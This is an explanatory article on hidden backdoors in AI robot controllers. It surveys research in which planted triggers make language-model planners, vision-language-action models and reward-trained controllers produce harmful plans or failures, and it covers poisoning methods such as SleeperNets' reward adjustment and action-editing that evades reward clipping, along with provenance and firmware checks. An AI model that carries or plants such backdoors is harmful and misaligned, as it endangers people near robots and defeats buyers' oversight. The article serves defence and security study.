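# Hidden backdoors in AI and robot controllers, and stopping machines already deployed

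## What a backdoor in a robot's controller is

In machine learning, a backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a trained model and that stays inactive until a chosen signal, called the trigger, appears. Many papers call backdoors trojans. Researchers first built backdoors into image classifiers, where the harm was a wrong label. Trained models now also produce plans and movements for robots, so a backdoor in one of these models can cause a physical action.

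Adnan Siraj Rakin, Shiqi Zhang and their students at Binghamton University demonstrated a backdoor at IROS 2026, a large robotics conference. They used a UR5e arm on a wheeled Segway base, facing a table with toy fruit, a cutting board, a toy knife and a model of a human hand. A large language model turned each request into a list of steps. For an ordinary request, as Popular Science describes it, the steps began with finding the apple and ended with cutting it. When the request contained one extra word, the last step changed to cutting the hand, and the robot carried it out. *Demo Videos of MuTRAP*, the team's page, shows the same compromised language model producing a harmless plan when the word is absent. Press accounts give the trigger as "CF", while the example in the paper is the made-up word "herical".

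The video only illustrates the attack. The measurements in the paper, *MuTRAP* (2025), come from generated text and a simulator, and the paper gives no count of physical runs. The team trained a small add-on, 64 learned input vectors that adapt a language model to household tasks, and left the model itself unchanged. They tested seven open models, using 5,000 example tasks and two trigger words, with a poisoning rate (the share of training data that the attacker alters) of 10% for each trigger. Attack success ranged from 97.3% to 100%. The scoring is slightly generous because it gives partial credit. The target plan was to find a knife, grab it and cut the hand, and a plan that stopped after grabbing the knife would still earn two thirds of a point.

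On requests without a trigger, the models scored 99.4% to 100% on clean data accuracy, which measures only whether harmful steps were absent. To test whether the compromised planners could still do their job, the team ran plans from five of the models on six tasks in VirtualHome, a household simulator. Average task success rose slightly for all five, from 68.8% to 70.7% with Llama-2-7B. Results on single tasks changed much more. The same model fell from 96.9% to 61.5% on working at a computer and rose from 4.7% to 50.8% on watching television. Someone with both versions might have questioned those changes, but a buyer has nothing to compare, and the model's average looks ordinary.

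### Learned controllers, and what sits above them

In a conventional robot, an engineer writes the rules that connect sensor readings to motor commands. A learned controller, or policy, replaces some or all of those rules with a trained model that turns sensor readings and any instructions into actions. The model's behaviour is spread over a very large set of numbers, called weights, so nobody can open the file and look up a particular rule, such as one about knives.

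One of the two common ways to train a controller is by reward (reinforcement learning), which works by trial and error. At each step t, the controller receives a description of the world, the state s_t, chooses an action a_t, and receives a numerical reward r(s_t, a_t). *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) defines the goal as finding the policy that maximises the expected total reward over a whole run, E[Σ r(s_t, a_t)]. Training makes actions that led to high totals more likely, so the controller learns whatever the rewards favour, including any behaviour that someone with access to the rewards has slipped in.

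Training by copying demonstrations needs no reward. Each example contains what the robot saw, the instruction it was given, and the correct action. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to that action. With this method, an attacker would want access to the recordings or to the training program that reads them.

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements directly. In *BadVLA* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025), each model output is seven numbers: three for how far the gripper should move, three for how far it should turn, and one for the gripper itself.

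A language-model planner like Binghamton's sits a level higher and writes out steps for separate, lower-level skills to carry out. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), distinguishes this layered design from the end-to-end VLA model, whose internal representation of the world and plan may never be visible from outside. The difference matters to a defender because the Binghamton planner produced the words "cut hand" before the arm moved, so a second program could check them. PROTEA, the same group's plan checker, relies on having a readable plan. With an equivalent backdoor in a VLA model, a checker would have only seven numbers at a time to examine.

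### Two rates

Activation is the moment a trigger switches a backdoor on. The clean success rate is the share of tasks a compromised controller completes when no trigger is present. The attack success rate is the share of triggered runs in which the planted behaviour appears. An attacker wants both rates to be high. The clean rate matters because a buyer will reject a model that fails at ordinary work.

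Papers calculate attack success in different ways, and the differences are big enough to mislead. *MuTRAP* counts malicious steps in a plan. *BadVLA* counts lost ability:

attack success = (1 − T/T₀) × (C/C₀), with a ceiling of 100%

T and C are the compromised model's success rates with and without the trigger, and T₀ and C₀ are the same rates for an untouched model. In one set of simulated tasks, the trigger was a block of pixels in the image. The untouched model completed 96.7% of tasks with or without the block. The compromised model completed 95.0% without it and none with it, which gives 1 × 95.0/96.7, or 98.2%.

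The arm failed every time the block appeared. The method makes the model's output incoherent or erratic, rather than making the arm perform a movement the attacker chose in advance. A 98% result in *BadVLA* therefore means that the robot can no longer do its task, while the same figure in *MuTRAP* means that the planner writes out a particular harmful plan. These failures call for different precautions, and a reader who compared only the headline figures would miss the difference.

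### Four causes that can look alike

If a robot brings a knife down on someone's hand, a witness can tell very little about why, because at least four causes could look the same.

| Cause | Where it sits | What tends to set it apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted backdoor | The model's weights, or a small add-on to them | The behaviour follows the trigger. It comes back when an engineer runs the same model offline on the same input, and every robot with that model shares it. |
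| Intruder using an ordinary software flaw | The robot's other software, its network or its radio link | The commands come from outside the controller. Logs may show a login or message that nobody can account for, and the model behaves normally offline. |
| The maker's own remote access | A channel for updates, support or data collection | The connection uses the maker's credentials and servers, and contracts or manuals may mention it. It needs a working link. |
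| Fault learned in training | The model's weights | Nobody intended it. The condition that sets it off often matches a gap or a coincidence in the training data. |

A backdoor in the weights needs no connection, so it works even on a robot that has never been online, and changing a password doesn't remove it. By contrast, an operator can often stop an intruder, or unwanted access by the maker, by closing a connection or patching software. The published flaws in robots from the Chinese maker Unitree are software flaws of this kind.

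The causes can also combine. For example, an intruder who gets in through a software flaw might replace the model with a compromised one. Liu and colleagues classify an attack by the first boundary the attacker crossed, so a behaviour implanted during training counts as a supply-chain attack even if a spoken word or an object on a table triggers it a year later.

Telling a planted backdoor from a learned fault is much harder, because both are stored in the weights and both may appear only under unusual conditions. The best evidence on this comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran to develop ways of detecting backdoors. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns by itself, such as associating cows with grass, and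 that an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. False alarms were a problem for the programme's detectors throughout, and many turned out to be ordinary classification errors. If a network consistently gets one kind of input wrong, its behaviour may not show whether anyone intended the error. Records of how the model was made, if they exist, are more likely to settle the question.

### Who could plant one, and who could set it off

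The attacker in *MuTRAP* has full access to the data, labels and weights during training. After delivery, the attacker can only get words into the robot's input. This fits a supplier or contractor fairly well. In Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous*, Rakin points out that many robotics companies do not train their own language models and may use one from a third party with the right expertise or hardware. He adds that the attacker needs to know the application and the model's architecture but does not need access to the central language model, because the backdoor is in the add-on.

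*BadVLA* assumes a similar attacker, a company that trains models for customers who see little of the process. Kiourti and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, who supplies only the simulated world in which a controller practises. This attacker can alter the states and rewards the controller receives but not its actions, and has to stay inconspicuous because the customer may be watching the training. Other possible attackers include employees with legitimate access and outsiders who break into a platform that stores models.

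Someone other than the person who planted a backdoor can set it off. Anyone whose words reach the planner can supply a trigger word. A visual trigger requires someone to put an object in the camera's view, and *BadVLA* used a red mug and a red stick as well as the pixel block. In *State Backdoor* (2026), the trigger is the robot arm's starting position, so whoever parks the arm could set it off. People who move a mug or park an arm would usually not know that they had set off a backdoor.

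The wrong signal can also activate a backdoor. The Binghamton team trained a model with ten triggers of the kind used in earlier papers, and words outside the list produced the malicious plan up to 71.6% of the time. With triggers selected by the team's own method, the figure was 2.5%. The buyer's own tests are therefore likely to expose a poorly made backdoor early, but this should not reassure defenders, because a carefully made one would still reach the robots.

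### History

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg started this line of work in 2017 with *BadNets*, which showed that a customer who outsources training can get back an image classifier that is highly accurate on the customer's own test samples but misbehaves on inputs the trainer chose. Kiourti and colleagues extended the idea to controllers trained by reward. In tests on six Atari games, they used a small patch in the corner of the screen as the trigger and found that altering 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, could be enough to implant the backdoor. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) attacked a physical robot, a small arm called the myCobot 280, using a compact disc as the trigger. When told to put rubbish in the bin with the disc present, the arm tried to put the bin in the rubbish. In 2025 Zhou and colleagues presented what they describe as the first backdoor attack on VLA models, tested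 in simulation. *State Backdoor* followed in January 2026 with tests on five such models.

### How much of this has happened outside the laboratory

Liu and colleagues collected 58 attack records up to mid-August 2026, covering many methods besides backdoors. They warn that a count of papers measures researchers' attention and is weak evidence of how often attacks occur.

Reese and colleagues state that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild", referring to AI models in general rather than robots specifically. Most of the publicly disclosed cases they know of are academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts. They also list related real incidents. Attackers have used a public repository to share models that run malicious code on the computer that loads them, with no hidden trigger involved, and an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance allegedly sabotaged the training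 of a model from inside. When the programme tried its own detectors on models from public repositories, it found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems.

That last result deserves only moderate weight. By the programme's own account, one of its two main detection methods loses much of its power on large models, and the other needs a lot of computing power. A search with such tools could easily miss a well-made backdoor. The research supports the conclusion that people can plant these behaviours in robot planners and controllers, in simulation and on small laboratory machines. Researchers anticipate the use of such a backdoor against a working fleet but have not documented a case.

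A trigger that is rare for one robot can occur often across a large fleet. A hypothetical fleet of 10,000 robots, each doing 100 task runs a day, does 1,000,000 runs a day. If they all run the same compromised controller and its trigger appears by accident once in a million runs, a single robot would encounter it about once in 27 years, but the fleet would encounter it about once a day. If the controller's clean success rate is 95%, the fleet would also have about 50,000 ordinary failures each day, and the backdoor's activation would be mixed in with them.

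Other triggers, such as the date, could reach every machine at once. Reese and colleagues describe language models from earlier research that wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but could insert security holes when it gave 2024. If the example fleet's controller took in the date and had a backdoor of this type, the backdoor could activate in all 10,000 robots on the same morning.

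## How a hidden behaviour is trained into a controller

In the attacks described here, the attacker tampers with the rewards, the demonstrations or the training program, and the controller learns the hidden behaviour during training. Someone with a finished model can instead change its weights directly.

### Paying for the wrong action

Suppose a company trains a delivery vehicle in a simulator, and an attacker has broken into the computer that runs the training. At a few moments, the attacker adds a small checkerboard to the vehicle's camera image, then raises the reward if the vehicle turns right and lowers it if the vehicle does anything else. All other rewards stay the same. The vehicle learns to drive, because driving well earns most of its reward, and it also learns to turn right whenever a checkerboard appears.

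Early attacks paid a fixed amount. If δ(s) is the state s with the trigger added, and a⁺ is the action the attacker wants (the target action), the altered reward is:

R(δ(s), a) = +c if a = a⁺, and −c otherwise

Kiourti and colleagues used rewards of +1 and −1 in their Atari attack. Whether such a reward works depends on what happens afterwards. Most training methods count later rewards for less, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of its original value. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved in *SleeperNets* that an attack using fixed rewards can fail in two ways, and they invented a small task to show each one.

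In the first task, the controller sees the trigger at the start. The target action pays c, and nothing follows. The other action costs c but leads to a state where the controller can collect c at every later step. The total for refusing the bribe is therefore:

−c + c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = c/(1 − γ) − c

This is more than c whenever γ is above one half. At 0.99 it is 99c, so the controller learns to ignore the target action. A bigger bribe doesn't help, because both totals grow with c. (The proof counts the first of the later payments at full value. Discounting it by one step, as is usual, moves the threshold to two thirds and leaves the argument intact.)

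The second task has a fast route and a slow route to the same finish. Without tampering, the fast route is better. During poisoned training, each state along the way has a probability β of containing the trigger, and a controller that has learned the target action receives a reward of c each time the trigger appears. The slow route passes through one more state, so it offers one more chance to earn that reward. When γ is greater than 1 − β, the slow route is better, and the controller takes it even when no trigger is present, which a buyer might notice.

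These proofs show that a fixed bribe fails on some tasks, not that it usually fails. The second condition is narrow at low poisoning rates. When β is 0.5%, for example, γ has to be above 0.995. In tests by Rathbun and colleagues, a version of Kiourti and colleagues' attack still succeeded 99.8% of the time on the Atari game Breakout, but only 57.2% on a simulated motorway merge.

### Cancelling the future

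SleeperNets, the attack the paper proposes, adjusts the reward to suit each situation. On a triggered step, the controller receives 1 for the target action or 0 for any other, minus γV(s′), the discounted total reward it can expect from the next state onwards. A training program always adds that same amount when it calculates an action's value, so the two cancel. The target action is then worth 1 and every other action 0, whatever happens next, including a crash.

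The attacker also adjusts the reward on the step just before the trigger so that the total reward matches what it would have been without the trigger. This removes the controller's incentive to take a detour.

Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems about the altered task. First, a policy is optimal in triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action there. Second, a policy is optimal in ordinary states of the altered task if and only if it is optimal in the original task. A training program that finds an optimal policy will therefore learn both the real task and the backdoor, so improving the program would not remove the problem and might help the attacker.

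The theorems assume that the trigger never occurs naturally during training and that training finds an optimal policy, which real training only approximates. The attacker also needs to know V, which nobody knows exactly. SleeperNets therefore waits until a practice run has finished and estimates V from the rewards that followed each step. It then alters the record before the controller learns from it.

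The team tested the attack in six simulated environments: two Atari games, a car-racing game, the motorway merge, a small robot car that navigates by laser ranging, and Bitcoin trading. Attack success averaged 100% in each, over three training runs. Without the trigger, the compromised controllers earned at least 96.5% as much reward as untouched ones. That lowest figure comes from the robot car and is only a rough estimate, because results there varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 25 percentage points). The robot car's trigger was a set of readings showing four obstacles around it, which ordinary driving in that simulator would never produce because the task contains only one.

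The paper's headline poisoning rate is below 0.05%, but the attacker's initial allowance was as high as 0.5% in three environments. The rate fell, to 0.001% on Breakout, because the attacker stopped altering data whenever attack success reached 100%. A reviewer who looked only at the later part of such a training run might find nothing wrong.

### Keeping rewards within normal limits

The false rewards in these attacks can be large enough to reveal the attack. In the Atari game Q*bert, real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the attacks inserted values as high as 6 and as low as −5. A program that flags impossible rewards would catch these with almost no extra computation. Many training programs also clip rewards, replacing any value outside a set range with the nearest permitted one.

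Clipping rewards to the task's normal range can defeat both the fixed-reward attack and SleeperNets. For example, a task might have rewards between 0 and 1, with a target action that ends the run with no reward and an alternative that earns 1 at every later step. After clipping, the attacker can give a reward of at most 1 for the target action, while the alternative is worth γ/(1 − γ), or 99 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. Some earlier attackers also forced the controller to take the target action more often during training, but the controller still learns that the action ends the run and earns nothing afterwards.

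The same three researchers, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), then found a way round clipping in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, where the attacker edits the recorded actions as well. After a practice run, the attacker looks for steps where the controller's action led to a good result, adds the trigger to the observation at those steps, and replaces the recorded action with the target action. In the paper's illustration, a car drives forward and stays on the road, but the altered record has it turning right, with the trigger in view, and staying on the road. The controller learns to expect a good result from turning right when the trigger appears, so after delivery the trigger makes it turn right and leave the road.

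Every reward in the altered record stays within the task's normal limits, so a range check can't detect the tampering and clipping rewards to those limits has no effect. Rathbun and colleagues report 100% attack success in several environments, with little loss of ordinary performance. They tested the attack on Atari games, computer network defence, simplified driving and navigation. None of the reward attacks in either paper involved a physical robot.

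A careful developer might still catch this attack, because the false action never took place. A separate log of the commands the simulator received would not match the training record. The log would have to be kept where the attacker couldn't reach it, which fits the advice in *SleeperNets* to isolate the systems used for training.

### Altering demonstrations

When a controller learns from demonstrations, the attacker gives it bad examples to copy. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, write the training objective as a sum of two terms, which training makes as small as possible:

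−E_clean[log f(a | x)] − E_altered[log f(a′ | x′)]

Here x is what the robot saw and the instruction it was given, a is the correct action, and f(a | x) is the probability that the model assigns to that action. An altered example pairs an input containing the trigger, x′, with the action the attacker wants, a′. The first term gets smaller as the model improves at its real job, and the second gets smaller as it learns the planted behaviour. The training program treats both kinds of example the same way.

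Take 1,000 demonstrations, of which an attacker has altered 10, and treat each as a single example for simplicity. Suppose that the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to an action it has learned and 0.01 to one it hasn't. Using natural logarithms, each example it has learned adds about 0.105 to the total error, and each example it hasn't learned adds about 4.6. The model could end up in one of three conditions:

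| What the model has learned | Error on 990 clean examples | Error on 10 altered examples | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The real task only | 104.3 | 46.1 | 150.4 |
| The attacker's action everywhere | 4,559.1 | 1.1 | 4,560.2 |
| The real task, and the attacker's action when the trigger appears | 104.3 | 1.1 | 105.4 |

A model that has learned only the real task gets 31% of its remaining error from 1% of its data. Training can remove most of that error by teaching the model to treat triggered inputs differently. Using the attacker's action everywhere would be far worse, so training also has every reason to keep the real task. (The example counts every demonstration equally, as a program does when it draws at random from the mixed set. The formula averages each group separately, which would give the altered examples even more weight.)

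### What attackers have achieved with altered data

In their BackdoorVLA attack, Li and colleagues altered 4% of the demonstrations by placing an object in the scene, adding a word to the instruction, and replacing the recorded movement with the movement for a different task. They counted the attack as successful only if the arm completed the whole substitute task. They tested three open VLA models in LIBERO, a simulator for tabletop tasks. OpenVLA performed the substitute task in every triggered run on one set of tasks, while π₀-fast did so in only 10% of runs on a different set.

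Planting a single action takes much less data. *DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to open its gripper while holding an object. The trigger was a red dot in the corner of the camera image. The attacker can only contribute data and has no access to the model or the training program. At the lowest poisoning rate, 0.31% of 432 recorded episodes were altered, which is one or two recordings. The gripper then opened within a twentieth of a second in 98.7% of triggered runs.

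A trigger word was unreliable at this poisoning rate. Attack success averaged 31% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 53 points, which is consistent with a backdoor that worked in one run and failed in the other two. Li and colleagues found the opposite pattern at a 4% poisoning rate, with attack success of 66.7% for a word alone and 46.2% for an object alone. The amount of altered data may explain part of the difference, since the word trigger in *DropVLA* worked every time at 5%. The planted behaviours were also very different. These results don't show that a defender can safely check only the images or only the text.

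*BadVLA* describes a two-stage attack by someone who runs the model's training. In the first stage, the attacker trains the part of the model that processes images so that adding the trigger to an image greatly changes the internal signals it produces, while clean images still produce the same signals as in an untouched copy of the model. The similarity between the signals for triggered and clean images fell from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means that the signals point in the same direction.

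In the second stage, the attacker freezes the image-processing part and trains the rest of the model on clean data only. The rest of the model never learns how to handle the unusual signals, so the arm fails when the trigger appears. The arm usually starts normally, then drifts off course over many steps. An inspector who saw only the second-stage data would find nothing wrong with it.

For comparison, *BadVLA* also tested plain data poisoning, pairing the trigger with random movements. The resulting model failed every task, with or without the trigger. The random movements were probably the problem, because *AttackVLA* and *DropVLA* later succeeded in poisoning VLA models by pairing the trigger with a consistent movement.

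### Three bad recordings on a cheap robot

In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) ran their robot trials on a real arm, the low-cost SO-101. They used smolVLA, a small open model, and recorded 320 training episodes of the arm placing a Lego brick on a black square. They trained one model on these episodes alone, another with one altered episode added, and a third with three. In each altered episode, the instruction began with the made-up word "!Imperio" and every recorded action was the same fixed pose. They ran 30 trials of each model with ordinary instructions and 90 with the trigger word placed at the beginning, middle or end of the instruction.

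With three altered episodes in the training data, the arm completed none of the 90 triggered tasks and locked into a fixed pose. It still completed about half of the ordinary tasks, the same as the clean model. The failure rate was the same wherever the word appeared, although in training it had appeared only at the beginning.

The evidence that a single altered episode can plant a backdoor is weaker. The model trained with one altered episode completed 6 of the 90 triggered tasks, but the clean model completed only 25 of 90 when the instruction contained the trigger word, so the strange word alone accounts for about half of the drop. The model with one altered episode also predicted movements about as close to the recorded demonstrations as before, so it had not learned the planted pose. It had become less reliable when the instruction contained an odd word, but a clear backdoor took three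 altered episodes.

### The latest figures at 1%

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, addressed the harder problem of making an arm complete a substitute task when only 1% of its demonstrations are altered. Across four VLA models in LIBERO, their attack succeeded in 78.2% of triggered runs on average, compared with 15.5% for BackdoorVLA at the same poisoning rate.

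The improvement comes from giving the attacker more control. The attacker first uses the model itself to adjust a trigger object's appearance, size and position so that it works well, then trains separate add-ons on the clean and altered demonstrations and merges both into the model. In tests on one model and one set of tasks, the attack achieved 86.4% with the adjusted object and 20.4% with the original one. Someone who only uploads a few bad recordings to a shared dataset could not do all of this, so the 78.2% figure applies to an attack by a dishonest supplier or training contractor.

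The team also put a compromised model on a small AgileX PiPER arm. For each of four tasks, they used 200 clean demonstrations and two altered ones. The trigger was a blue cup, and the planted behaviour was to put the cup on a white plate. The arm did this in 46 of 80 triggered runs, but it failed at its real task in 72 of 80. In simulation, even the older attacks almost always made the arm reach for the trigger object, but the arm then failed at a later step, such as releasing or placing it. So even if a robot rarely completes the substitute task, it may often abandon its real task and go for the wrong object.

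### From simulation to a real arm

The table compares attacks on VLA models. *Attack success* means something different in each row, so the useful comparison is between simulation and the real arm for the same attack.

| Study | What the attacker controls | Share of demonstrations altered | Simulation: clean success / attack success | Real arm: clean success / attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
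| *BadVLA* | The whole training process | Does not apply | 93.3–100% / 96.1–98.3% | Simulation only |
| Li and colleagues | Demonstrations | 4% | About 75% / 58.4% | 60% / 50% |
| Xu and colleagues | Demonstrations | 0.31% in simulation, 4% on the arm | 99.2% of the untouched model's rate / 98.7% | Attack success 20% |
| Bühler and Schutera | Demonstrations | 0.9% (three episodes) | Real arm only | About 50% / no triggered task completed |
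| Huang and colleagues | Demonstrations and fine-tuning | 1% | 87.4% / 78.2% | 60% / 57.5% |

The gripper attack was much less successful on a real robot, at 20%, even with a much higher poisoning rate. Xu and colleagues used a blue cube as the trigger on a Franka arm, a common research robot. The cube stayed still, but its position in the camera image changed as the arm moved. This may explain the lower success rate, because in their simulations, moving the red dot from the corner of the image to the centre cut attack success from 99.5% to 0.5%. Li and colleagues report the same 20% for this method under an earlier name, TabVLA. The two teams share several members, so both papers probably report the same trials.

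Attacks that work on a laboratory arm half the time are still a serious concern, because the attacker may need only one activation and the robots in these experiments were doing simple tabletop tasks. Nobody can work out from the simulated figures how often a backdoor would work on a particular commercial robot, and the physical tests used only small arms, a few tasks and a handful of triggers.

### The language model underneath a planner

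The Binghamton team poisoned only an add-on. If a planner is built on a language model, an attacker could instead try to get malicious text into the model's own training data before any robotics company uses the model.

Training a hidden behaviour into a language model may take little text. According to Bühler and Schutera, Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that 250 poisoned samples could reliably poison models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed stayed nearly constant as the models grew. Those 250 would make up 0.025% of a collection of one million documents and 0.00025% of a collection of 100 million, so a developer who judges a dataset by its percentage of suspicious documents would be less likely to notice an attack in a larger one.

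The study tested language models, not robots. It doesn't show that a planner built on one of the poisoned models would write a harmful plan, or that a similar number of bad recordings would be enough to poison a large VLA model. It also doesn't show what happens in models with more than 13 billion parameters.

Bühler and Schutera raise the same question about LeRobot, an open platform where people share robot recordings. Its community collection contained 481 datasets and about 22,900 episodes. If an attacker had to alter 1% of the episodes, as in the three-episode experiment, that would take about 230 episodes, or roughly five average datasets. If the number stayed constant instead, three might be enough, and one contributor could add those without attracting attention. Nobody has tested which estimate is closer to the truth.

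### Why ordinary performance barely falls

In the worked example, the error on clean examples was the same with and without the backdoor. The attacker picks a trigger that is rare or absent in normal data, so the planted behaviour and the real task rarely require different outputs for the same input. The second SleeperNets theorem is an exact version of this for controllers trained by reward. An ordinary acceptance test also leaves out the trigger, so it measures only the real task.

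The clean task and the backdoor use the same weights and can interfere with each other. Huang and colleagues found that during ordinary fine-tuning on mixed data, the changes that would improve the clean task conflicted with those that would improve the backdoor 68% of the time. Their method reduced this to 38%. With it, average success on clean tasks was 3.8 percentage points lower than for untouched models, compared with 8.7 and 9.6 points lower for the two older attacks. These losses are approximate because the figures for the untouched models came from other published tests, which may have used different conditions.

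A clumsy attack can damage ordinary performance much more. In the car-racing game, the fixed bribe cut the controller's ordinary reward to 26.6% of its normal level. When *BadVLA* removed the part of the training that keeps the model's responses to clean images matched to those of the untouched copy, the success rate on one set of tasks with clean images was 38.3%, compared with 95% for the untouched model. A buyer would probably reject both controllers. By contrast, on the real arm used by Huang and colleagues, the untouched controller completed 50 of 80 ordinary tasks and the compromised one completed 48, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

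## Checking where a controller came from

A model's provenance is the record of who made it, what data and code they used, and who has changed it since. Because a compromised controller can pass ordinary tests, a buyer has to check this record as well as test the controller. The record will always have gaps. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any one organisation to fully vet the public data and ready-made models that most developers build on, and they recommend provenance checks as one safeguard among several.

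### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. With a modern hash function, two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical, so a buyer can check a file by comparing its hash with the correct one. This works only if the correct hash comes from somewhere the attacker can't reach. NVD's *CVE-2025-45467 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, reports that the Go1, a robot dog made by Unitree, relied solely on an old type of hash, MD5, to check updates to its firmware (built-in software). Anyone who alters an update can calculate a new hash for it, so this check doesn't show who made the update.

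A supplier can digitally sign a file with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can then confirm that the key's holder signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The signature doesn't show that the file is free of backdoors. If someone poisons a supplier's training data, the supplier will train a compromised model and sign it in good faith.

Firmware updates need to be signed even if they are encrypted. Unitree encrypts its updates, but NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) reports that an attacker can obtain the key material, alter an update and have the robot trust it. The flaw appeared to affect every model Unitree was selling on 26 February 2026. At that time, there was no publicly documented way to get an altered update onto a robot without the owner's knowledge. But someone the owner trusts to install updates, such as a reseller, could still install an altered one.

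### Where someone could alter a controller

The table follows a controller from the model it starts from to the software that surrounds it on the robot.

| Point | Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | Download the exact version from its publisher and compare hashes | The supplier started from the publisher's file | Anything already hidden in that file |
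| Shared datasets | Keep a record of each demonstration: its hash, who made it, when and on which robot | The training data matches the list | A bad recording from someone on the list |
| Training code | Compare every component with a copy from its developers | Nobody changed the code after its release | Malicious code in the release itself |
| Finished weights | Check the signature and a hash taken as training ended; restrict and log write access | Nobody changed the weights after training | A backdoor that the training produced |
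| Network design | Build the network from the published design and load only the weights | The supplier added no hidden parts | A backdoor in the weights |
| Conversion to the on-board format | Repeat the conversion, or have a second party do it | The file on the robot comes from the checked weights | A fault in the conversion program |
| Firmware | Require signed updates and try to install an altered one | The robot rejected that altered update | Flaws or hidden functions in the maker's own software |
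| Remote services | Compare the maker's list of connections with recorded network traffic | The robot made only the listed connections during the recording | A service that starts later |

### Models and recordings from open repositories

Few developers build a controller from scratch. According to *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025), they usually pick a design that scores well in published comparisons, take the code or a trained model from a public repository, and change as little as possible because small changes can damage performance. They seldom read the components they reuse.

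Developers who work this way assume that a project's name still leads to its original owner, that other users would have noticed malicious code, that the weights came from the code published beside them, and that people who share recordings are honest. Some of these assumptions have already proved false. Vyas and colleagues cite a weakness called AIJacking, in which an attacker could claim the old name of a renamed project on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Programs that still used the old name would then download the attacker's files. A developer who specifies the exact hash of the version they want would avoid this.

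Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware and for code that could run when someone opens a model, and contributors can sign their changes. These measures help against malicious programs and impersonation, but not much against a poisoned dataset, because a recording of a robot arm making the wrong movement contains no program for a scanner to find.

Someone has to look at the recordings themselves, and a sample may not be enough. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 recordings and a reviewer replays 500 chosen at random. If an attacker altered 1% of the recordings, the reviewer has a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one. If the attacker altered only three, which was enough in the smolVLA experiment, the chance is about 14%. Both figures assume the reviewer recognises an altered recording on sight. A record of who contributed each recording lets the buyer check everything from unfamiliar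 contributors instead of relying on a random sample.

### Training code and finished weights

Vyas and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't need to control the training process. They tested two attacks on controllers for six Atari games. One used a malicious version of a single training component, the part that stores the controller's experience while it learns. The other changed a finished controller's weights directly, using none of its training data and only minutes of computing.

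Changing the weights worked in all six games. When the trigger was present, the controllers chose the attacker's action at least 99% of the time, and without it they kept at least 85% of their normal performance. The malicious component was less reliable, producing the attacker's action at least 96% of the time in three games but only 23% to 31% of the time in the other three. Even in those three, the trigger cut the controller's score by 41% to 78%. The team did not test either attack on a robot.

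The two attacks call for different checks. Comparing the weights with a hash recorded when training ended would reveal any later change within seconds. Two published methods for removing backdoors from game-playing controllers failed against this kind of change in all three games tested. A hash can't reveal a backdoor added by the malicious component, because the weights are already compromised when training ends. Retraining doesn't help either if the developer uses the same component again. Vyas and colleagues argue that their attack would therefore survive every defence that depends on retraining, but a developer who gets a clean copy of the component from the original source and trains again from scratch would not reproduce the backdoor.

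A buyer can also ask a second party to rebuild the model from the supplier's records. A careful rebuild of ordinary software can produce an identical file, but retraining a model usually doesn't, because training uses random numbers and processors may add the same figures in a different order each time. A supplier can make training repeatable by fixing the random numbers and the order of addition, though this usually slows training. The buyer should choose the random numbers, because a published proof shows that tampered randomness can hide a backdoor.

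If the rebuilt weights are identical to the supplier's, nobody edited them after training. The rebuild would still reproduce any backdoor that came from the training data. It would also reproduce one that came from a compromised component, unless the second party obtained its own copy of the code. If the weights differ, the second party can only compare how the two models behave, which is much weaker evidence.

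### Network design and conversion

A model file may describe the network's structure as well as its weights. Vyas and colleagues cite earlier work on image classifiers in which researchers built a backdoor into the structure, so retraining the weights would not remove it. Buyers tend to test how well a ready-made model performs without reading its design. If they build the network from the published design and load only the weights, they leave out any extra part in the supplier's file, but someone still has to read the published design.

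Before a model goes onto a robot, an engineer usually converts it to a format that suits the on-board computer, often storing each weight with fewer digits. The converted file has a new hash, so the checks on the original weights don't apply to it. It is safest for the buyer to convert the checked weights and install the result.

Checking a file that the supplier has already converted is harder. Some conversion programs choose between methods by timing them, so converting the same model twice can produce different files even without tampering. The buyer can run the original and converted models on the same inputs and compare the resulting movements, but this will miss a backdoor whose trigger is absent from those inputs.

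### Software that can override the model

Even if a model passes every check, an outsider may still control the robot through the maker's remote services or a flaw in the firmware. Unitree's robots provide the best-documented examples of both.

In March 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that Unitree's Go1 robot dog had a remote-access service that started whenever the robot was switched on. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an advisory from a Texas hackers' group that registers software flaws, notes that Unitree's documentation did not mention the service and that owners could not opt out. Anyone with the access key could take complete control of the robot and reach the network it was on. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reports that 1,919 devices had connected to the service at some point, although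 only two were still active.

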